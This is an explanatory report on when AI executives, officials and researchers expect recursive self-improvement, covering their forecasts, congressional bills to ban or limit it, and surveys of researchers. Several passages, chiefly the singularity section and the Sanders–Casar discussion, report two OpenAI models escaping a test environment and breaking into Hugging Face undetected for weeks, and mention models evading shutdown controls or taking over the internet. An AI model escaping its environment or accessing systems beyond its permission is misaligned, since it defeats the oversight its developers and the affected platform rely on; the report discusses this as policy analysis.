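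In the same post, Altman predicted that 2026 would bring systems that could work out novel insights, and he was right. That summer, Axios reported OpenAI's announcement that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. More tentatively, he predicted that 2027 would bring robots that can do real-world tasks.

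In an October 2025 livestream, Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was aiming for an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman as calling the dates "plausible". In a written recap, he admitted that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Pachocki expected deep learning to keep improving with scale, particularly as models spend more computing power on each problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* reports that he also thought superintelligence could be less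 than a decade away.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "research intern" to mean a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Constantin (2026) reported in *'We now have an AI research intern'* that Altman repeated the claim on stage later that month.

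OpenAI met its target on time, but with an intern that needs a good deal of supervision. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern for tasks that take a person a few days. The September definition kept the task length but had the intern working under human direction. OpenAI also didn't specify what success rate a system must reach to qualify. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, and the tasks in the definition are several times longer.

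OpenAI has kept the date of its second target but changed what the target is. In October 2025 it described the 2028 researcher as a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems working in tandem with human researchers might do "a significant fraction of our research". The September announcement mentions an automated researcher that works under human supervision. If AI systems did 40% of OpenAI's research in March 2028 but people led every project, the company could say it had met the June version of the target, but it would have missed the October one.

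Neither version requires full RSI. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", and that it should not necessarily pursue rapid RSI.

### The singularity and Pachocki's essay

In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Two OpenAI models had recently escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to an article from the University of Sydney, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined the singularity in 1993 as the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what follows. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that Altman means something more gradual, which begins while people are still in charge and daily life seems normal.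 Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group objected that the models were trying to complete a task people had set and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Altman's claim that the singularity had begun was wrong by Vinge's definition, because people still chose the research goals and ran the infrastructure. Altman's own definition makes the claim almost impossible to disprove, since every new capability can count as further evidence for it. The claim is therefore of very little use in predicting when RSI will arrive.

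On the day OpenAI announced its intern, Pachocki (2026) made a stronger claim in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could be sustained into RSI. He named no year, but expected the systems of the next few years to "increasingly drive their own development".

Outsiders can't check the internal results, but Pachocki also gave a public reason. He argued that over periods of several years, AI keeps getting more intelligent as companies train it on larger computers, and that most new algorithms are discoveries made along the way. He sees automated research as a more dramatic way to turn computing power into intelligence. He also thinks AI can have very large effects once it surpasses people in enough abilities, even if not in all of them.

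In the essay, Pachocki also acknowledged that current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. Research taste is one of the hardest to measure, so AI could progress much faster on benchmarks than towards full RSI. His forecast is also conditional on AI development continuing on its current path, and he hoped companies would slow down.

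### Jack Clark's argument for 2028

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a more detailed argument for a date than any other company leader. In his May 2026 essay *Import AI 455*, he put the chance of AI research with no human involved at about 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% or more by the end of 2028. He relied mainly on public information, so readers can check his evidence more easily than Pachocki's.

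Clark didn't expect the event in 2026, so nearly all of the 30% belongs to 2027. If 2027 passes without it, another 30 of the remaining 70 percentage points belong to 2028:

chance in 2028, if it has not happened by then = (60 − 30) / (100 − 30) ≈ 43%

If the chance is spread evenly across 2028, his median falls around the end of August that year. If the event hasn't happened by then, he would conclude that the current approach has some fundamental deficiency that people must fix with a new invention, which could take much longer.

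Clark begins with code, because AI systems consist of software. Models can now fix real bugs in software projects and complete longer and longer tasks. Many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take a few hours, which is within the time horizon of current models. He then turns to tests of research skills.

| Test | What the AI system has to do | Earlier result | Later result |
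|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix reported faults in real software | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, spring 2026 |
| METR time horizon | Complete tasks that take people a given time, with 50% success | About 30 seconds, 2022 | About 12 hours, 2026 |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code and data | About 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| MLE-bench | Compete in 75 machine learning contests | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
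| Anthropic's training test | Make the code that trains a small model run faster | 2.9 times faster, May 2025 | 52 times faster, April 2026 |

A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the training code in the last test four times faster. Clark also points out that agents can now supervise other agents, so a company can give them projects that need several kinds of specialist. In one Anthropic experiment, a team of agents beat a human baseline on an AI safety problem, although the method did not carry over to a production model.

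Clark admits that every benchmark has flaws but relies on the trend across all of them. This addresses flaws that differ from one test to another. But in all of these tests, somebody has chosen the task in advance and decided how to score it, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't fix that shared flaw.

PostTrainBench, another test Clark discusses, is closer to building a successor. An agent receives a small language model and has to train it further to improve its scores. In April 2026, the models trained by the best agents scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that professional teams had produced. AI systems were still some way behind people, even on a small version of the work with the goal set for them.

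Clark thinks AI rarely advances through ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the time, researchers take a system that works, make some part of it larger, find out what breaks and fix it. He calls this "'meat and potatoes' engineering work" and argues that AI can already do much or perhaps all of it. So AI could improve itself without being very creative, though more slowly than if it also had new ideas.

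The weakest step in Clark's argument is from engineering to research as a whole. He acknowledges that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, which is why he says he doesn't expect full automation in 2027. But he doesn't quite settle whether AI needs such ideas to build its successors. If it doesn't, their absence should affect how fast AI improves more than when the loop can begin. If it does, the benchmarks provide much less support for 2028, because none of them tests whether AI can have such an idea.

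The evidence on creativity has changed since he wrote. In May he could cite a project in which a Google system attempted about 700 mathematical problems and produced 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians involved considered interesting. Mathematical results in the following months were much stronger and make his forecast more plausible. It is still uncertain, because AI systems do poorly at choosing research problems and designing ways to measure progress.

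Clark also describes the event in two slightly different ways, as a system that could plausibly build its own successor and as a frontier model that can train a successor version of itself. A model could meet the second description by repeating Anthropic's existing training process from start to finish and producing a successor no better than itself, which wouldn't be recursive improvement.

In an interview with Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark said that progress would, if anything, accelerate further. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself*, published the following month, is more cautious. It calls RSI "not inevitable" and dates the stage at which Claude builds its successors only as "20XX?", though it considers a stall in the trend unlikely.

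### Grading Dario Amodei

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his best-known forecast on 10 March 2025. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in "three to six months" and said it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. A caption in Fortune (2025) omitted the "may", which made the twelve-month forecast a firm prediction.

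Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry's, he was clearly wrong. The more generous interpretation is that he meant Anthropic's. In October 2025, a month after the deadline for 90%, he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this by saying that it applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* instead estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that engineers added to Anthropic's shared codebase. The share was closer to 90% only if one also counted code such as single-use scripts.

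In January 2026 the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said Claude wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's official figure for May 2026 was lower, at more than 80% of merged code.

On that measure, Amodei's forecast took at least fourteen months to come true, when he had allowed six at most. He was right that Claude's share would rise, since it had been in the low single digits before February 2025. His public claims about the result were less accurate than the company's published measurement.

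Amodei's forecasts about RSI are more recent. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the feedback loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next. He also allowed that powerful AI could be "considerably further out". If this forecast slipped by the same factor as the one about code, that point would come between spring 2028 and autumn 2030. One earlier forecast is weak evidence for such a correction, but the calculation shows how much the date depends on whether his short-term forecasts have become more accurate.

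At Davos that month, Amodei said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most, perhaps all, of what software engineers do, which means by January 2027. In June 2026 Anthropic's engineers were still setting goals and directing and reviewing Claude's work, so AI looks unlikely to be doing all of it by then. In a February interview, Amodei warned against confusing writing all the code with doing all of an engineer's job. In the same interview, summarised by Patel (2026) in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years and was almost certain of it by 2035.

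By September, Amodei thought the loop was already having a large effect. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it was helping to improve itself (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, which gives his claim some support. Amodei also worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. That forecast is about dangerous capabilities, which AI could reach without being able to build its own successor.

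Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the Guardian in December 2025 that people would have to decide sometime between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful, a step he called "the ultimate risk". His forecast assumes that the systems will be capable of this by then, but RSI might not begin in those years, because people could decide against it.

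### Other companies

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has given longer timelines than the leaders of Anthropic. At Davos in January 2026 he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%. He has since described the present as "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which sounds more urgent but doesn't include a new date. In August he gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist and concentrate on the future of AGI.

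Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At Davos in January 2026, he moved the first date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and the second to 2030 or 2031. In the summer of 2026 Musk, like Altman, was saying "We are in the Singularity", a remark no easier to test than Altman's.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" (quoted in prinz, 2026, *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*). He described the improvement as slow, so it resembles Altman's larval RSI. In April 2025, he had told Dwarkesh Patel that AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI research within 12 to 18 months, which meant by October 2026. This forecast was probably right, given how widely AI companies had adopted coding agents by then. It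 was less ambitious than Amodei's because "most" can mean 51%.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks that lawyers, accountants and other office workers do at a computer. This isn't a prediction of when RSI will happen, because an AI system could prepare accounts and contracts very well without being able to decide which new training method deserves a month of a company's computing power.

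Richard Socher's start-up, Recursive, is built around self-improving AI. It raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026). When Socher discussed self-improvement at a conference in December 2026, he gave no date. He said it was "on a spectrum" and would not start suddenly. AI would still need computing power, and at Recursive people define the rewards and environments for the AI's self-improvement.

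This is weaker than full RSI because people still control the goals. It also explains why someone might work on RSI every day and see no need to forecast when it will arrive. If self-improvement increases gradually, a date means little unless it refers to a specific milestone, such as the first model that AI systems produce without human decisions.

### What they mean by AGI

These dates differ partly because the leaders define their terms differently. When asked in October 2025 when AGI would happen, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and instead gave OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. That answer is more precise but is about a different milestone. OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which includes far more than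 AI research.

Amodei avoids the term "AGI" and talks about "powerful AI" or a "country of geniuses." He means models that are as capable as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and can do any work a person can do remotely on a computer. His definition excludes physical work, which is one of the main reasons to predict a later date. Musk compares AI with the smartest person but doesn't specify which abilities count.

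Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists. In February 2026 he suggested testing for this by training a system only on knowledge available in 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Schmidt uses almost the same example to argue that current methods aren't enough.

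These executives could agree about everything an AI system can do and still give dates several years apart, because they are predicting different milestones. Suppose that in 2028 a system can do any job at a computer as well as the best specialists, but has never produced a theory as original as relativity. Amodei could say that his "country of geniuses" had arrived, and Suleyman could say that AI had automated office work, but Hassabis would say that AGI had not yet been achieved.

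Forecasts of AI that builds its successors are closer together. Amodei's estimate begins in 2027, Clark's median falls in 2028, and Kaplan expects the decision by 2030. But all three work at Anthropic and see much of the same evidence. Clark's forecast also isn't fully independent of OpenAI's March 2028 target, because he cites OpenAI's plans as one reason to expect progress.

Amodei and Hassabis also disagree about the self-improvement loop. When they appeared together at Davos, Hassabis said it was not yet known whether AI could improve itself without a person involved. Like Schmidt, he expected AI to automate coding and mathematics first. He said the natural sciences often need experiments and that finding the right question is harder than answering it. Amodei expected models that are good at coding and AI research to help build the next models faster. He was less sure how fast the loop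 would close, because AI can't speed up some parts of it, such as chip manufacturing and model training.

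## What policy figures and governments expect

Legislators and officials rarely say when they expect RSI, but their proposals depend on its timing. For example, if a bill gives a regulator eighteen months to prepare limits on automated research, the limits will be ready in time only if full automation takes longer than that.

### Advisers and the White House

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, comes closer than most to giving a date. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), he expected AI to enlarge each frontier lab's effective workforce "within a year or two", from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. The larger numbers would therefore arrive between early 2027 and early 2028, about when Amodei thinks AI might start building its next generation autonomously. Ball was predicting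 when AI research would be automated, though, and a lab could have a hundred thousand AI workers while people still chose every project.

Ball doesn't expect a recognisable moment when RSI happens. He thinks the automation is in an important sense already under way, and that almost all of it will take place behind closed doors. Mowshowitz agrees that there will be no single moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point when RSI has clearly begun. At that point, people are less and less involved, and progress is accelerating in a way that should continue through what would once have been many years of advances. Forecasters can use this definition, but it would be awkward in a law because regulators could apply it only by predicting that the acceleration would last.

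In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "doomer narratives" had wrongly predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He pointed out that the leading models performed about equally well. That is evidence against one company pulling far ahead, but it is little evidence about self-improvement, because several companies with similar coding agents could all speed up together.

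A task force called the Super Intelligence Force has led the administration's AI policy since October 2026. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) identifies the director as Clayton and lists Vice President JD Vance among the members.

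The name "Super Intelligence Force" is not a forecast, because President Trump had already ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports. Federal documents that use the new term may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as chatbots. Trump told the United Nations in September that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

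*Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that Trump outlined no specific actions for the force when he announced it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. The administration has given no date for recursive self-improvement (RSI).

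Some Republicans in Congress have raised the subject more directly. Senator Jim Banks urged federal agencies to use voluntary testing to evaluate AI systems that can improve themselves without human oversight, according to LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*.

### Bills that would ban or limit RSI

Four proposals in Congress deal with self-improvement. None had become law by early December 2026.

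| Proposal | What it would restrict | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence, and systems with "precursor" traits such as the capacity to automate AI research | Immediate pause on advanced AI until a new agency has set rules |
| Casar's narrower bill | RSI, which he has not yet defined | A priority for the Congress that begins in January 2027 |
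| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Models that recursively improve themselves | Until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Growth in capabilities beyond limits that a regulator may set | Most measures after 18 months |

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, gave no date for superintelligence when they announced a bill on 3 September to ban it. They based their argument on recent incidents, such as the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.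 Their argument depends on whether companies can control the models they already have, so someone who thinks recursive self-improvement is decades away could still accept it.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half of that definition is closer to what most forecasters call AGI, so the ban might apply sooner than its name suggests.

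The clause on precursor traits goes further. One such trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the bill would bar anyone from developing, owning, funding or deploying a system that has it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors had already described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". By their own account, then, companies already have systems that the bill would ban. Legislators who want an immediate pause may not mind. But Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and it is hard to tell from its wording which coding agents a company could keep.

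Casar posted "Ban RSI" in November, a day after METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. He later told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill, which mentions RSI once and never defines it. A narrower bill that borrowed the broader one's list of traits would ban much of what AI companies do now, while one that covered only full RSI would ban something no company has yet achieved.

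Representative Ro Khanna of California is closer to the second version. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), his planned bill would cover models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. It would also place independent auditors inside every frontier lab, where they could see research that Ball expects companies will otherwise conduct in private.

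Opponents of a ban have mostly focused on its drawbacks. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called it "a profound mistake" in a statement (ITIF, 2026), because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. But the drawbacks of a pause depend on when RSI arrives. If RSI is a year away, a pause gives regulators time they would not otherwise have, but if it is twenty years away, the country gives up those benefits long before the danger arrives.

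### Eighteen months and the forecasts

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft in early December. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They call the bill the first to address recursive self-improvement (RSI) directly, and say its biggest problem is the 18-month wait.

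Even if Congress had passed the draft the week it appeared, most of its measures would not have started until June 2028. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 on the same assumption. Clark's forecast allows a rough calculation, if his chance of AI research with no human involved rises evenly from 30% to 60% over 2028:

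chance by early June 2028 = 30% + (5/12 × 30%) ≈ 43%

If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, which would still be quick, the measures would start in December 2028, when Clark's figure is close to 60%. On his forecast, the limits would more likely than not take effect after the event they were meant to control. Someone who shares Schmidt's earlier estimate that the transformation will come in about 2031 would be much less worried.

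The delay doesn't prove that the sponsors expect RSI after 2028. A new regulator needs time to hire specialists and write rules, and Beyer wants Congress to act "swiftly" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders. Jacobs says that power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A model that quietly does most of a lab's research might not appear to pose such a danger, especially to officials who can't yet see what happens inside the lab.

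The SAFE draft would have government evaluators test models before companies release them or deploy them internally. Two rival bills are weaker on internal use. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a company can use a model for research without releasing it, so RSI could begin before the rule applied. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

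An older Senate bill, S.2938 of 2025, would take longer to produce any limits. It would set up a testing programme to help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human control. According to congress.wiki, the responsible secretary would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent framework, which Congress would still have to pass into law.

### China and international statements

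Chinese authorities have also begun to discuss an intelligence explosion. In November 2026 *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay presents the explosion as a possibility, so it is better evidence of how seriously the party takes the danger than of when it expects RSI. Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

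At a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, proposed a red line: AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve it and help. The rule covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies. The statement has no legal force, and its signatories didn't need to agree on when AI would gain this ability, since the rule would apply whenever it did.

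Suppose a lab's agents rewrite its training code every night and a researcher approves the changes each morning. The lab would probably satisfy the Beijing rule, because a person takes part and approves the changes. It would probably break the Sanders–Casar ban, because its agents can automate AI research. Under the SAFE draft, the outcome would depend on whether officials considered the approval meaningful oversight. It might be if the agents propose twenty changes a night, but if they propose four thousand, the researcher can read almost none of them, and the lab is close to full RSI even though a person still signs off.

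Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts write with the support of over 30 governments. In the February 2026 edition, they thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems began to speed up AI research. METR's November estimate is evidence that AI has begun to speed up this research at one company, on well-defined tasks, but it doesn't settle whether a dramatic acceleration will follow.

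### Salvaggio's question about the self

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the term describes one thing. He asks what the "self" is when a lab's agents are many copies of the same trained model. Each improvement loop also needs a signal that shows whether a change helped. He quotes a technical paper that describes every such loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". A test can provide that signal for code. Salvaggio argues that a model can't yet produce equally good signals for every part of its own design, so progress on tasks with checkable answers doesn't show that it can improve itself as a whole.

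He also expects a closed loop to deteriorate, because copies of one model tend to converge on the same tasks and, without new input, reinforce each other.

His best evidence comes from an experiment in the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results without seeing the papers, and the scientists graded their work. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the rest, even though they didn't have to come up with the questions. They didn't respond to feedback or start again when an approach had obviously failed.

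Legislators can focus on the wrong danger when they think of AI as having a self. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the Office of Rep. Brad Sherman, describes his bill as setting aside AI that people use as a tool and concentrating on AI that might become a self-aware "creature" with its own objectives. A company that told its agents to build a better model would still be using AI as a tool, however fast each model led to the next, so it would fall outside the bill's focus.

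Recursive self-improvement doesn't require an AI system to want anything or to regard its successor as itself. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI system needn't be conscious or hostile to be dangerous. In their analysis, the danger depends on what the system can do, what people allow it to do and which safeguards surround it.

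Current loops aren't closed either. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that hires specialists to turn their work into training exercises. An expert in company takeovers, for instance, might supply realistic documents, spreadsheets and criteria for a good result. Frontier labs buy thousands of these exercises, and AI agents could increasingly help to make them. The specialists add the variety that Salvaggio thinks the loop lacks. However, a lab that still depends on them hasn't reached full RSI, so his objection is still a reason to expect full RSI later than partial RSI.

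His question also matters for the wording of some proposals, because a ban on models that improve themselves might not cover a lab that uses one model to train a separate successor. The scientists in Beijing covered this case by including new systems in their rule. The SAFE draft avoids the problem because officials can limit the computing power used in a training run, or ask who approved it, without deciding whether a model is improving itself or training a successor.

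## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers find

Many AI researchers know the newest systems as well as their companies' executives do, and they can speak anonymously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss self-improving AI. They interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a frontier lab (defined in the study as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic) and four had left one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

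The team found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at machine learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme in AI safety that funded the study. The team looked for dissenters and asked participants to suggest people who would disagree with them. Even so, these methods were unlikely to reach researchers who had never taken the subject seriously.

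### What the 25 researchers expected

Participants heard a definition when a term first came up. An intelligence explosion meant AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needed people. The definition of research automation was much broader, covering any system that could "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", which a good coding assistant arguably did already. The essay that coined the team's term for such systems had required AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. The team loosened this requirement to avoid leading participants, so participants who expected research automation weren't necessarily expecting a SAR.

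Twenty of the 25 participants placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mostly because it would amplify all the others. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Many participants therefore thought recursive self-improvement was possible but were not convinced that it would be explosive.

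Seventeen described roughly the same sequence, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles.

The study gives two figures for how many participants expected companies to keep such systems to themselves. In the abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve them for internal use. In the detailed results, 20 gave a clear answer about models capable of AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend. Many of those who expected secrecy said that selling such a model would help competitors and use up scarce computing power. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. On the other side, a start-up founder said that labs have to raise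 billions every year and need revenue to show investors. If those who expected secrecy are right, outsiders may not learn about full RSI until some time after it begins.

Field also asked about red lines, including the Beijing rule against AI that improves itself without human approval, and participants were divided. A forecasting researcher thought that the more concrete a threshold became, the less it had to do with the danger. A company researcher thought that AI might reach a threshold such as automated research and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Several participants preferred requiring companies to report how much of their research AI was doing.

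### A clear path or major obstacles

Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. The company researchers also said they discussed RSI regularly at work and that their leaders encouraged this. An academic said that raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Differences in the two groups' incentives and in what they get to see may explain part of this split.

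With only seven people on one side and nine on the other, recruiting two or three different people could have changed the result. Field and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to categorize the transcripts and did not measure how much independent human readers would agree with one another. The split also had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, which he pictured as an enormous search through the settings that affect a model's performance.

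Computing power was the constraint participants raised most often, in 11 interviews. Some thought engineers would solve the problem by building more, while others expected physical limits to prevent explosive growth. Data came up in five interviews, and one lab researcher thought it would be the limit on how far self-improvement could go.

Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student explained that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but a model learns what is typical in its data, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ideas in advance. Two participants thought recognising valuable ideas was the only difficulty, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk. A lab researcher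 said that once a model could rank its own answers reliably, human time would no longer limit progress.

Even so, the same doctoral student expected that within one or two years AI would find ways to make the initial training of language models significantly more efficient. This is compatible with his doubts because a company can measure efficiency.

Few participants gave a date for a milestone, but one lab researcher came close. He assumed that METR's time horizon would keep doubling every four months and wanted to know when it would reach 40 hours, perhaps five doublings away. That would take 20 months, until spring 2027. METR's figure for February 2026 was about 12 hours, less than two doublings short of 40, so AI was ahead of his schedule.

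### The dates, and how the wording moves them

Only larger surveys give median dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. A journal published the final version in 2025, but the answers date from October 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, repeatedly surveys a newer panel. It includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

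| Respondents | Asked in | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI authors | October 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
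| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | AI succeeds on 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2028 |

The date in the second row is 69 years later than the date in the first, but the two should be close, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. The survey team assigned the two versions of the question at random, so differences between the groups of respondents probably don't explain the gap. Perhaps people picture surgeons and nursery teachers when they read "every occupation", but something more like a list of exercises when they read "every task". A headline that gives only one of these dates leaves out most of the uncertainty.

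The medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

Neither date is a forecast of RSI, because both questions also cover physical work. The survey had a separate question about when machines could automate the job of AI researcher. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that respondents skipped this question more often than any other regular question, though 90% of those who saw it answered.

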